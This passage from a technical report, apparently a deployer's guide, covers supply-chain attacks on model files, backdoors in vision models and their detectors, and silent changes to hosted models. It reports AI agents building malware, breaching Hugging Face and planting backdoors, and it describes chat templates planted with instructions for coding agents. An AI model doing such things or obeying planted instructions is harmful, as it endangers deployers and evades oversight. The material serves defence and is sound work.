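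Every correction changes the system, so the old test results no longer apply. For example, cropping a picture changes the model's confidence, so a threshold chosen before the warehouse started cropping may now accept too many wrong readings. The warehouse should settle all the corrections and thresholds before testing the complete system on new notes, including notes photographed in conditions the system used to handle well.

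Abstention makes this test larger, because only notes the model accepts count towards the 299 error-free ones the warehouse needs. If the model accepts 80% of notes, the warehouse has to photograph about 374.

| Access needed | Correction | Main cost | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and surroundings | Lamps, framing guides, retake prompts | Equipment and staff time | Staff bypass the prompt |
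| Pictures before they reach the model | Normalising | Software and a little delay | Good pictures get worse |
| Inputs and outputs | Several altered copies | One model run per copy | All the copies produce the same error |
| Outputs | Rule checks | Writing and maintaining the rules | Wrong values pass, and unusual but correct ones fail |
| Outputs with a useful confidence score | Abstention | Staff review and labelled cases | Confident errors after a shift; uneven coverage |
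| Inputs and outputs of two models | Comparison with a second model | A second model and review of disagreements | Shared errors look like confirmation |
| Internal features, and sometimes weights | Adaptation during use | Computing time and detailed logs | Errors reinforce themselves, and behaviour drifts |
| Weights, or a supplier's training service | Fine-tuning | Labelled pictures, training and a full retest | Loss of abilities that the new examples don't cover |

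## Harmful code in model files and on model-sharing sites

A downloaded model's files may contain code that runs when the deployer's software opens them. This code can do harm before the model is running and the tests and corrections described so far can start. It might copy the server's passwords without changing the model's answers, in which case no accuracy test would reveal it.

### From the maker to the deployer's machine

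The warehouse's document parser reaches its server in several steps:

1. The maker trains the network and saves the weights, along with a configuration file that describes the network's design and sometimes program files that the design needs.
2. The maker uploads these files to a sharing site such as Hugging Face, which keeps them in a *repository*, a named folder with a history of versions.
3. Someone else may convert the weights to another format, or compress them for a smaller machine, and publish the result under their own account.
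4. A loading library on the warehouse's server, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, downloads the repository by name, builds the network from the configuration and fills in the weights.
5. The parser runs with whatever access the server gives it, perhaps including the stock database and the internet.

Even if the maker is honest, harmful code can enter at a later step. Conversion is one of the easier steps to check. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that converting a file usually gives the same output from the same input, whereas repeating a training run does not. The warehouse can therefore convert the maker's original itself instead of using the stranger's copy.

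The software that loads a model also depends on code written by others. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects of the kind common in AI systems and found that they depend on 11,508 packages in total. Early in 2026, attackers published a harmful release of one such project, LiteLLM, that stole cloud passwords and keys. A single parser needs only some of these packages, but they still contain far more code than anyone at the warehouse could read.

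### Where code can enter

Many models still come in Python's *pickle* format, which the neural-network library PyTorch uses to save weights. Weights are numbers and can be stored without code, but a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can start other programs, and they run when the file is loaded unless the loading software restricts them.

Some repositories also include Python code because the loading library does not yet support the model's design. Transformers runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. New document parsers sometimes require this setting, which lets a stranger's code run with the server's permissions.

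Models that take text usually come with a *chat template*, a small program that combines the user's words with any standing instructions into the exact text the model receives. A harmful template can add instructions the user never sees. If the software runs the template without restrictions, the template may also run code on the machine.

An entire repository can be fake. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found one that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). It copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The site showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, but HiddenLayer believes the count was almost certainly inflated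 to make the repository look legitimate. A high download count is therefore weak evidence that a model is genuine or that an attack reached many people.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an account deletes or transfers a model, software that still fetches it by its original name may receive a different model from someone else.

### An attack that tried several routes

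JFrog, another security company, reported a case on 24 November 2026 that used most of these routes (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 published a fake language model containing code to steal passwords. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine, and the code posted the agent's own keys to Hugging Face. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

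The fake model had harmful code in its program files, its pickle files and its template. The default settings in Transformers and in PyTorch 2.6 or later would have blocked all three. Transformers doesn't run a repository's programs without permission and restricts what templates can do, and PyTorch refuses such pickle files. Some other servers run templates without restrictions and would have been exposed.

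Five hours later, the same account published a second model that had program files but no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it, though it too needed the user's permission to run. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### Flagged models in working software

In January 2026, Protect AI, a security company that scans the models on Hugging Face, listed 16,977 models in its database as unsafe to load or run. Nguyen, Le and Babar searched public code on GitHub for the names of these models and found 3,757 of them (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, October 2026).

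Flagged models also spread through fine-tuning. Other people had built 419 models from them. The most popular starting point was the object detector YOLO11, with 100 models built directly from it.

To see how developers use flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test files. They traced each model's name through the code to the function that downloads or loads it, then extracted the most common patterns. None of these patterns included a check of who had made the model or whether its files had changed. Any conditions in the code served other purposes, such as choosing which model to load or checking whether a copy was already on the disk. This suggests that checks of a model's maker or files are rare, although a search for common patterns can miss checks that only a few projects make and can't detect those that people make outside the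 code.

The study also examined 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model, and in 553 the code lacked protection against that model's weakness. Of these, 533 involved formats that can run code on loading. In 272 of those 533 cases, the developers had called a function that the study classes as having no safeguard, and in the other 261 they had left out a safeguard or turned it off. Some of the 261 are probably less dangerous than they appear, because PyTorch 2.6 and later versions keep the protection on by default when the code leaves out the safety setting.

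### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that the scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a format used mainly to run language models locally. People or programs had downloaded them 2,428 times. There may be fewer victims than the title suggests, because a person can download a model several times or never run it.

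Two of the models, both from one account, made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each contained a program for remotely controlling a Windows computer, hidden after the weights in a part of the file that loading software ignores. The program couldn't start by itself, but on the day of the scan the account changed the templates so that the models would begin their answers with a command that started the program if the user ran it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), earlier downloads contain the program but not the changed template. The other three models, from a second account, had templates containing instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

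The two studies counted very different things:

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Düzgün |
|---|---|---|
| Models counted | 16,977 | 5 |
| Reason for counting them | A scanner flagged a weakness | The files contained a confirmed attack |
| Formats | Several | GGUF only |
| Date of the data | January 2026 | November 2026 |

A flagged file could run code or behave unsafely, whether or not anyone intends harm. The flagged model that appears most often in public code, which Hugging Face made for testing software, is unlikely to be an attack. The same is true of YOLO11, which comes from its developer, Ultralytics.

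The scan's count of five covers only GGUF models that were still online, so it is also not the total number of malicious models on Hugging Face. It could not have included the repositories in JFrog's case, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. Five out of 3.27 million repositories is not a meaningful rate either, because many of them contain no GGUF files.

All five are language models. An ordinary image classifier has no chat template and rarely comes in GGUF, so the scan provides little evidence about the risk of downloading one. Vision-language models and the document parsers built on them are more exposed because they use chat templates too. Düzgün notes that models in other formats carry the same kind of template in a separate file. The warehouse's stock system wouldn't run a command that appeared in the parser's output, but a harmful template could still include an instruction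 for the parser to change quantities, and staff would probably mistake the changes for ordinary misreadings.

### When the safe setting fails

Safe defaults protect a deployer only if the loading library enforces them. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw that let a model's configuration file run untrusted code even when the user had refused to allow any. The flaw affected Transformers from version 4.56.0 until the fix in 5.3.0, on machines with the optional kernels package installed.

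Pluto, a security company, reported the flaw to Hugging Face in February 2026, and the fixed version came out within ten days, on 4 March. The public security advisory followed 81 days later, on 24 May, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) covered Pluto's own disclosure on 4 June. Until the advisory appeared, the only public notice was a brief mention in the release notes that didn't indicate the flaw's severity. A deployer that waited for a security advisory before updating stayed exposed until at least late May, even though installing the March update would have protected it.

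Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions while the flaw was live. That figure greatly overstates the number of exposed machines, since the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto argues that machines with the kernels package were the more valuable targets, because they tend to be powerful servers that hold cloud passwords and company data.

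Similar flaws have affected software for images. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists one in the code that loads LightGlue, a model that matches points between pictures. There too, the downloaded configuration could override the user's refusal to run outside code. Zafran's *FaceHugger Vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers* reports others in an image-generation library, which applied its safety check to only the first of two download requests. In April 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that defeated PyTorch's safe mode for pickle files. Given these repeated failures, Pluto's advice to treat loading a model as running code, whatever the settings, seems right.

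### The breach of Hugging Face

Attackers can target the sharing site itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, took passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder was an AI agent. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that one of its models was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agent reached was solutions to security tests, stored in five datasets, according to the security company Elastic.

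Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models, and it checked that its software packages were clean. But an intruder with the right passwords could in principle replace a genuine model under the maker's name, and a deployer would have no reason to distrust the account. A deployer that recorded the hashes of its models before July could check whether they had since changed.

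### What each defence proves

**Weights-only formats** prevent attackers from running code through the weights file. A safetensors file, the best-known kind, starts with a list of each array's size, number type and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only copies these numbers into memory. It also rejects a file that the listed arrays don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't add a program after the weights as in the GGUF case. However, the format doesn't protect against harmful templates, configuration files or programs stored beside the weights.

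**Pinning by hash** ensures that the deployer runs the same files it tested. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes that number, since the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 2^256. The warehouse can record the hash of every file it tested and set its software to load only files whose hashes match.

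Anyone who had pinned one of the two GGUF models before 26 November would not have received the changed template. But pinning would also have kept the hidden program, because a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the deployer recorded the hash. The hash also doesn't show how the maker produced the model. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can repeat a training run exactly, so there is no second copy to compare with the first.

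Pinning a *library* can be harmful if the deployer never updates it. A warehouse that had pinned Transformers at an affected version would still have the June flaw. It should keep the model pinned but update the library, then rerun its tests, because a new library version can change the parser's output.

**Signatures** also identify the maker. The maker computes the hash of the files and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these files. It could expose a look-alike repository, or a file that an intruder had replaced, provided that the maker signs its models, keeps the secret key away from the repository and gives deployers the public key through a channel they trust.

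A valid signature doesn't show that a model behaves well. Attackers can sign malware with their own key, and an honest maker can sign a model without knowing that its weights contain planted behaviour.

**Scanners** search files for code and structures that attackers are known to use, so a clean result means only that the scanner found none of these. JFrog's second model passed scans for harmful pickle files because it had none, and Düzgün warns that antivirus programs don't detect a compressed program hidden in a GGUF file.

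A scanner's warning can also be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of 3 million models are malicious, and a scanner catches 90 of them but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 15,000 harmless models, so only about one in 170 flagged models is malicious. A deployer should still take the warning seriously, because finding a version of the same model in a safer format is usually easy.

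**Isolated loading** means opening the model on a machine, or in a closed-off part of one, that stores no passwords and has no internet connection. This limits what harmful code can do, even if it exploits an unreported flaw, but doesn't show whether the files are safe. The warehouse's parser only needs to receive pictures and return text, so the server can block every other connection. If the weights come only as a pickle file, the warehouse can open that file in isolation, save the weights as safetensors and move only the new file to its main server. Isolation would not stop an employee from copying a command from a model's answer and running it on another computer.

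**Lists of components**, often called bills of materials, record which models, libraries and versions a system contains. They are useful even where laws or contracts may not require them. When the advisory for the Transformers flaw appeared in May, a deployer with an accurate list could have found its affected machines in minutes. The list would not have helped during the 81 days before the advisory, because the flaw had not been made public.

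For models, the list should also include the model that each one was fine-tuned from. Nguyen and colleagues traced 24 models built by other people back to a flagged text classifier. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors, and most had never been scanned, so a deployer that looked up only its own model might find no warning.

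## Backdoors hidden in a model's weights

A backdoor, also called a trojan, stays inactive until its trigger appears in the input. The trigger might be a small sticker, a faint pattern across the whole picture, a slight warping of the image, or an everyday object such as a pair of sunglasses. A parcel classifier with a backdoor could mark any parcel that has a certain sticker on it as "undamaged".

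Anyone can reproduce an ordinary failure, such as the errors at dusk, by taking photos in the same conditions. The person who planted a backdoor knows exactly when the model will fail, but the deployer doesn't. A backdoor also differs from harmful code in a model file because it consists only of weights. A weights-only file can therefore contain one, and a scanner that searches for code won't detect it.

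Research on backdoors in image classifiers goes back to BadNets (2017). According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), BadNets showed that a few mislabelled training pictures stamped with a small patch could be enough to plant a backdoor. The resulting network gave the attacker's label to nearly every picture with the patch, and its accuracy on other pictures hardly changed.

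The supplier may not know about the backdoor, because suppliers often gather training pictures from the web without checking every one. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, planted a reliable backdoor in a CLIP model by altering 0.01% of its training data, which would be about 300 pictures in a collection of three million.

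### How an encoder passes on a backdoor

Many deployers use a pretrained image encoder to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then train their own small classifier on those lists. One kind of backdoored encoder returns nearly the same list for every picture that contains the trigger, so the classifier gives all these pictures the same answer, whatever else they show.

Suppose the warehouse builds a damage classifier on a downloaded encoder, and z* is close to the numbers for an intact box. The classifier will label every parcel with the trigger as undamaged. Training g won't correct this, because none of the warehouse's pictures contain the trigger. Another company that uses the same encoder to sort shoes will get the same z*, but its classifier will give it a different label.

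*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with several published attacks. A house-number classifier built on one backdoored encoder gave the attacker's answer for 99.48% of triggered images. In another test, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 processed images through a backdoored encoder, and the attacker's chosen subject appeared in 99% of its captions for triggered images. The language part of LLaVA was clean, so checking that part alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

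### Why acceptance tests miss backdoors

A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so a random test can reveal it only by including the trigger by chance. If the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a billion, the probability that a million random test pictures include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

A 95% chance would take about three billion pictures.

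Even a small trigger can be this rare. If 30 pixels were each equally likely to be dark or light, any particular arrangement of them would occur about once in 2³⁰ (1.07 billion) pictures. Real pixels tend to resemble their neighbours, which makes speckled arrangements rarer still. An everyday object is a riskier choice for the attacker, because a test set might contain it many times. If the trigger were the warehouse's own red sticker, testing the same images with and without the sticker could expose it.

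A test may not reveal the backdoor even if one of its pictures contains the trigger. A classifier that is 98% accurate makes about 20,000 errors on a million pictures, and one more caused by the trigger would be hard to notice. If the attacker's label happened to be correct for that picture, there would be no error to find.

### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that stay dormant in the released encoder until the deployer fine-tunes it on clean pictures. A deployer who knew the trigger and tried it on the downloaded model before fine-tuning could therefore see nothing wrong.

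The experiments tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2 encoders on six datasets, including house numbers, two collections of aerial photographs (RESISC and UC Merced) and slides of lymph tissue. In one experiment, the attacker wanted a ResNet-50 to label aerial photographs "parking lot". The trigger succeeded on 0.01% of RESISC pictures before fine-tuning and 87.05% afterward. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 92.87%.

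The backdoor also worked when the attacker had prepared it with RESISC and the deployer fine-tuned on UC Merced:

| Encoder | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Triggered pictures labelled "parking lot" | Pictures that the trigger changed to "parking lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| CLIP | 92.3% | 61.0% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% |

The last column is the stricter measure because it leaves out pictures of real parking lots and doesn't count pictures the model already mistook for one. The difference matters most when there are few labels. On the tissue slides, which had only two labels, an older attack on ResNet-50 scored 57.0% by the first measure and 1.9% by the second, so its trigger did almost nothing. The new attack's trigger changed the answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 71.8% of the slides that showed a tumour.

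The attacker has to anticipate the deployer's task fairly closely. A backdoor prepared for house numbers changed 45.22% of answers when the deployer fine-tuned the model on house numbers, but only 0.04% when the deployer fine-tuned it on handwritten digits.

The warehouse should check both the downloaded model and the fine-tuned one, and check again after any repair that involves more training. Jin and colleagues removed little-used neurons from the fine-tuned ResNet-50, which cut the trigger's success rate from 87% to 20% but also cut ordinary accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean pictures restored accuracy to 92% but brought the trigger's success rate back up to 48%.

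A clean result from such a check is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, though. Two standard detectors, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, flagged none of five backdoored ResNet-50 encoders before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five but identified the wrong labels. CLIP-Inspector, which works only on CLIP models, flagged all five backdoored models it was tested on and reduced the trigger's success rate to 2.15%, with accuracy on ordinary inputs at 95.07%.

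### What each defence assumes about the trigger

Most defences work only against certain kinds of trigger. The main families in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues make these assumptions:

| Defence | Method | Assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Remove pictures whose internal features form an unusual group | It makes the altered pictures stand out from the rest |
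| Reconstructing the trigger | Search for a small change that forces many pictures into one label | The same small pattern works on every picture |
| Pruning | Remove neurons that ordinary pictures hardly use | It works through a few such neurons |
| Cutting out regions | Find the region that dominates the answer and paint over it | It is compact and sits in one place |
| Disturbing the picture | Blend or degrade the picture and watch how the answer changes | It responds to the disturbance differently from ordinary content |
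| Purifying the picture | Rebuild the picture with a generative model | It is a detail that rebuilding will lose |

An attacker can choose a trigger that breaks the assumption behind a defense. Some attacks produce a different pattern for each picture, which leaves no common pattern to reconstruct. WaNet, an attack from 2021, warps the whole picture slightly, so there is no region to cut out. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, purifying the picture could well preserve it, because sunglasses look like a normal part of the picture. A deployer can rarely clean the training data.

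The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme in which several teams built backdoor detectors and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The first is to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. The second is to reconstruct the trigger, which needs much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

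Detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another, so a detector that works well on image classifiers may not work on document parsers. The teams also found no way to be certain that they had removed all of a backdoor.

### Checking pictures as they arrive

A deployer can also leave the model alone and look for triggers in incoming pictures. BackdoorIDS, the detector that Huang, Li and colleagues built, does this by covering up more and more of each picture:

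1. It divides the picture into 256 patches and covers them one at a time in random order.
2. The encoder turns each partly covered version into a list of numbers. The detector uses only the first three-quarters of the series, because even a clean picture's numbers change sharply once almost everything is hidden.
3. A clustering program groups similar lists together. If they form more than one group, the detector flags the picture.

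This works because a trigger dominates the encoder's output. As more of a picture containing a trigger is covered, the output changes very little until enough of the trigger is hidden, and then it changes abruptly. The output for a clean picture changes gradually.

BackdoorIDS needs only the picture and the encoder's output, with no training data or collection of clean pictures. The warehouse could run it on a downloaded encoder but not on a hosted service that returns only labels. Huang and colleagues tested it against four attacks, one of them on two encoders:

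| Attack | Encoder or model | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00% | 23.78% |

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one parcel in 10,000 had a trigger, staff would have to check roughly 1,700 to 2,800 harmless parcels to find it. A looser setting reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. Heavy JPEG compression can also defeat the detector, which stopped recognising triggers on CLIP with a vision transformer when the quality setting fell below 40 out of 100. All four attacks are older than BackdoorIDS, so these results don't show how well it would detect a trigger designed to evade it.

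### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the whole problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Let h be a model from honest training and h′ a model from an attacker's training. A test D examines a model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

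|P(D(h′) = "backdoored") − P(D(h) = "backdoored")|

is negligible. Such a test would accuse honest models about as often as backdoored ones.

The first result applies to any classifier and covers testers who can only submit inputs and see outputs. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes its answer only if it is. Without the attacker's secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so nobody can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). The result doesn't guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who inspects the weights.

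The second result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to much simpler networks, with a single hidden layer whose weights are random. For one type, the output is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where honest training draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ. The attacker trains on the correct data with the correct procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden regularity. Adding a secret vector to the input then reverses the sign of every cosine, and so reverses the answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

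If the assumption about lattice problems is right, the second result rules out a general method for checking every possible model for backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and nobody has proved it for the deep networks that deployers download.

One suggested defence doesn't require finding the backdoor. The deployer adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. This cancels any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a stronger trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

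Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers can't get this kind of secrecy if they plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so attackers can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

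The proof assumes that the defender has the weights, knows the training procedure and has representative examples of triggered inputs. Because logs may contain such examples after an attack, the result is more useful then than before a deployer accepts a model. The proof also doesn't cover a supplier who alters the weights or the random numbers directly.

### Evidence of real attacks

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately planting a trigger in a vision model outside research. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, and that the programme's detectors had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems when run on models from public sharing sites. In July, the security company Semgrep reported no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models (*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the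 AI Supply Chain*, 2026). The five malicious models that Düzgün reported in November used hidden programs and altered templates rather than learned triggers.

This is reasonable evidence that such attacks are uncommon, but detectors miss many backdoors, and a successful attack might look like an ordinary error. Planting a backdoor is also becoming cheaper. In *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, Faisal (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents planted backdoors in open vision-language models, some of them used for reading text, for less than $30 each.

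The nearest known case in a public vision model was apparently an accident. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption in a widely used training collection. They suspected that models had learned the cake as a trigger, so they searched a public OpenCLIP model, trained on a related collection, for a pattern that had this effect. The pattern they recovered worked on 98.92% of ImageNet test pictures.

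That doesn't prove the cake pictures were the cause, since a search can sometimes find a pattern that forces a label even in a model nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them like planted ones. A deployed model could therefore have a working trigger even if everyone who built it was honest.

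## Hosted models that change without notice

The warehouse can keep its downloaded parser the same as the version it tested by pinning the hash of every file. It can't do this for its image service, because the supplier can replace the model without changing the address, account or price. A *silent change* is a change to a hosted model that the supplier doesn't tell the deployer about. It doesn't have to involve tampering, and the new model may even be better on average.

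### What can change behind one address

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that a supplier can alter a service's behaviour without touching the weights. For an image service, the possible changes include:

- The weights, if the supplier trains the model further.
- Numerical precision, if the supplier compresses the weights to save money. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision of each model.
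- Image resizing. If the service starts shrinking pictures to half their former width, a crack two pixels wide becomes one pixel wide before the model receives it.
- The label vocabulary. Software that looks for "damaged" will find nothing if the service starts returning "dented".
- The confidence scale. The labels may stay the same while their scores rise or fall.
- The model itself. DeepSeek's model name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

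### How a better model can cause more errors

Suppose the warehouse automatically accepts a label when the model's confidence score is at least 0.90, and sends the other parcels to staff. The supplier then installs a more accurate model that tends to give higher scores.

| Per 1,000 parcels | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in total | 100 | 70 |
| Labels accepted automatically | 700 | 950 |
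| Wrong labels among those accepted | 14 | 50 |
| Parcels sent to staff | 300 | 50 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but more than three times as many wrong labels go unchecked. A higher threshold might solve the problem, but the warehouse won't look for one unless it knows that the scale of the scores has changed. If every score fell by 0.1 and the labels stayed the same, the change would be easier to notice, because almost nothing would reach 0.90 and staff would have to check nearly every parcel.

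In October 2021, Google Cloud announced an improved text-recognition model in its *Service announcements* and warned that the distribution of its confidence scores would change.

### Early measurements

For *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020), Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues sent 6,680 images to a widely used vision service every eight days from November 2018 to March 2019. The first and last responses differed for 331 images (5%). The service's address had not changed, and its release notes contained little detail.

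In 191 of the 331 cases, the new top label described a different aspect of the picture, for example "blue" instead of "neighbourhood". In the others, it became more general or more specific. The top label for one picture of a sheep changed from "sheep" to "mammal", although the confidence for "sheep" had risen from 0.962 to 0.982. "Mammal" is also correct, but software that read only the top label would no longer have found the sheep.

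That study covered a single service and didn't measure accuracy. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected 1,761,417 predictions from commercial image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and test set, improving in some and declining in others. A single update made Google's image-tagging service 1% less accurate on one set of photographs and 3.7% more accurate on another.

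The largest change was at Everypixel, a smaller image-tagging company. On a set of more than 120,000 photographs, its accuracy fell by more than 20%, and fewer than 30% of its predictions stayed the same. Its average confidence rose on every image set tested while its accuracy fell, so a customer who watched only the confidence scores would have thought the service was improving.

Many of a model's answers can change even when its accuracy barely does. An Amazon service that classifies reviews as positive or negative changed about 10% of its answers on one test set, while its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With only two possible answers, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so roughly 4.5% of the answers became right and 5.5% became wrong.

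### What newer studies add

There is little recent evidence on vision services. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) reports that Amazon's face-recognition service was more accurate in 2024 than in 2022. The researchers had used different pictures each year, so they sent the 2022 pictures to the 2024 service. The improvement remained, and they concluded that Amazon had probably changed the model.

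*DISCO* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral's text-recognition model, concludes that the newer one, OCR 3, is worse than OCR 2, and recommends that deployers stay on OCR 2. The versions have separate names, so this was not a silent change, but software that always requested the newest version would have switched to the worse model.

Nobody appears to have published regular measurements like HAPI's for the image and document services of 2025 and 2026, so there is no good current estimate of how often these services change or how often a change makes them worse.

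Changes to hosted language models are better documented than changes to hosted vision models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks, over more than four months, of 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve models. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might have expected to stay the same. When the researchers asked two of the companies about earlier suspected changes, both declined to give details.

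Even a dated version may not behave the same a year later. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to make investment decisions about startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The prompts in September 2025 and September 2026 were identical, but the overall pattern of bias differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The evidence is only suggestive, because no single bias passed the strictest test for a change and the 2025 records don't include the model name that the service returned. It also can't show whether OpenAI changed the model or only the way it ran. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that infrastructure changes, which happen a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model.

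### Pinning a version and losing it

Pinning a hosted model means requesting a specific version instead of a general name that the supplier can reassign to a different version. All nine model developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered versioned names, but only five documented versions that a customer could pin. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model it served was the one described in its safety report. The hosting company Replicate came closest. It identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, but customers still have to trust it to run the version they request.

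A pinned version lasts only until the supplier retires it. Facchini compared the notice that suppliers said they would give with what happened to the models in the study:

| Supplier | Stated minimum notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | The model studied is still in service |
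| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Documents give only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

Google also began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing the older model. The old name still works, so a customer's software would keep running without an error. Suppliers set these notice periods in policies they can change, unless a contract makes the periods binding.

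Services built for images and documents vary just as much. When Google updated its text recognition in 2021, customers could try the new model before it became the default, and could go back to the old one for a while afterwards. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* give 2 August 2022 as the last day for the old model, ten months after the first announcement. Google's document service now has dated versions, but Google Cloud's *Document AI release notes* announced on 17 February 2026 that several older ones, including a passport reader from 2021, would stop on 30 June.

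Microsoft has given much longer notice for Azure Image Analysis, which it will retire on 25 September 2028. By contrast, in the 18 May 2026 entry of its text-recognition release notes, Yandex wrote only that it had updated its models. A customer would have had to test the service to find out what had changed.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

A supplier can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Researchers have built tests that check for this by comparing the service with a trusted copy of the advertised model. Honest suppliers also run the same model in slightly different ways, so a difference suggests substitution only if it is larger than honest variation would produce.

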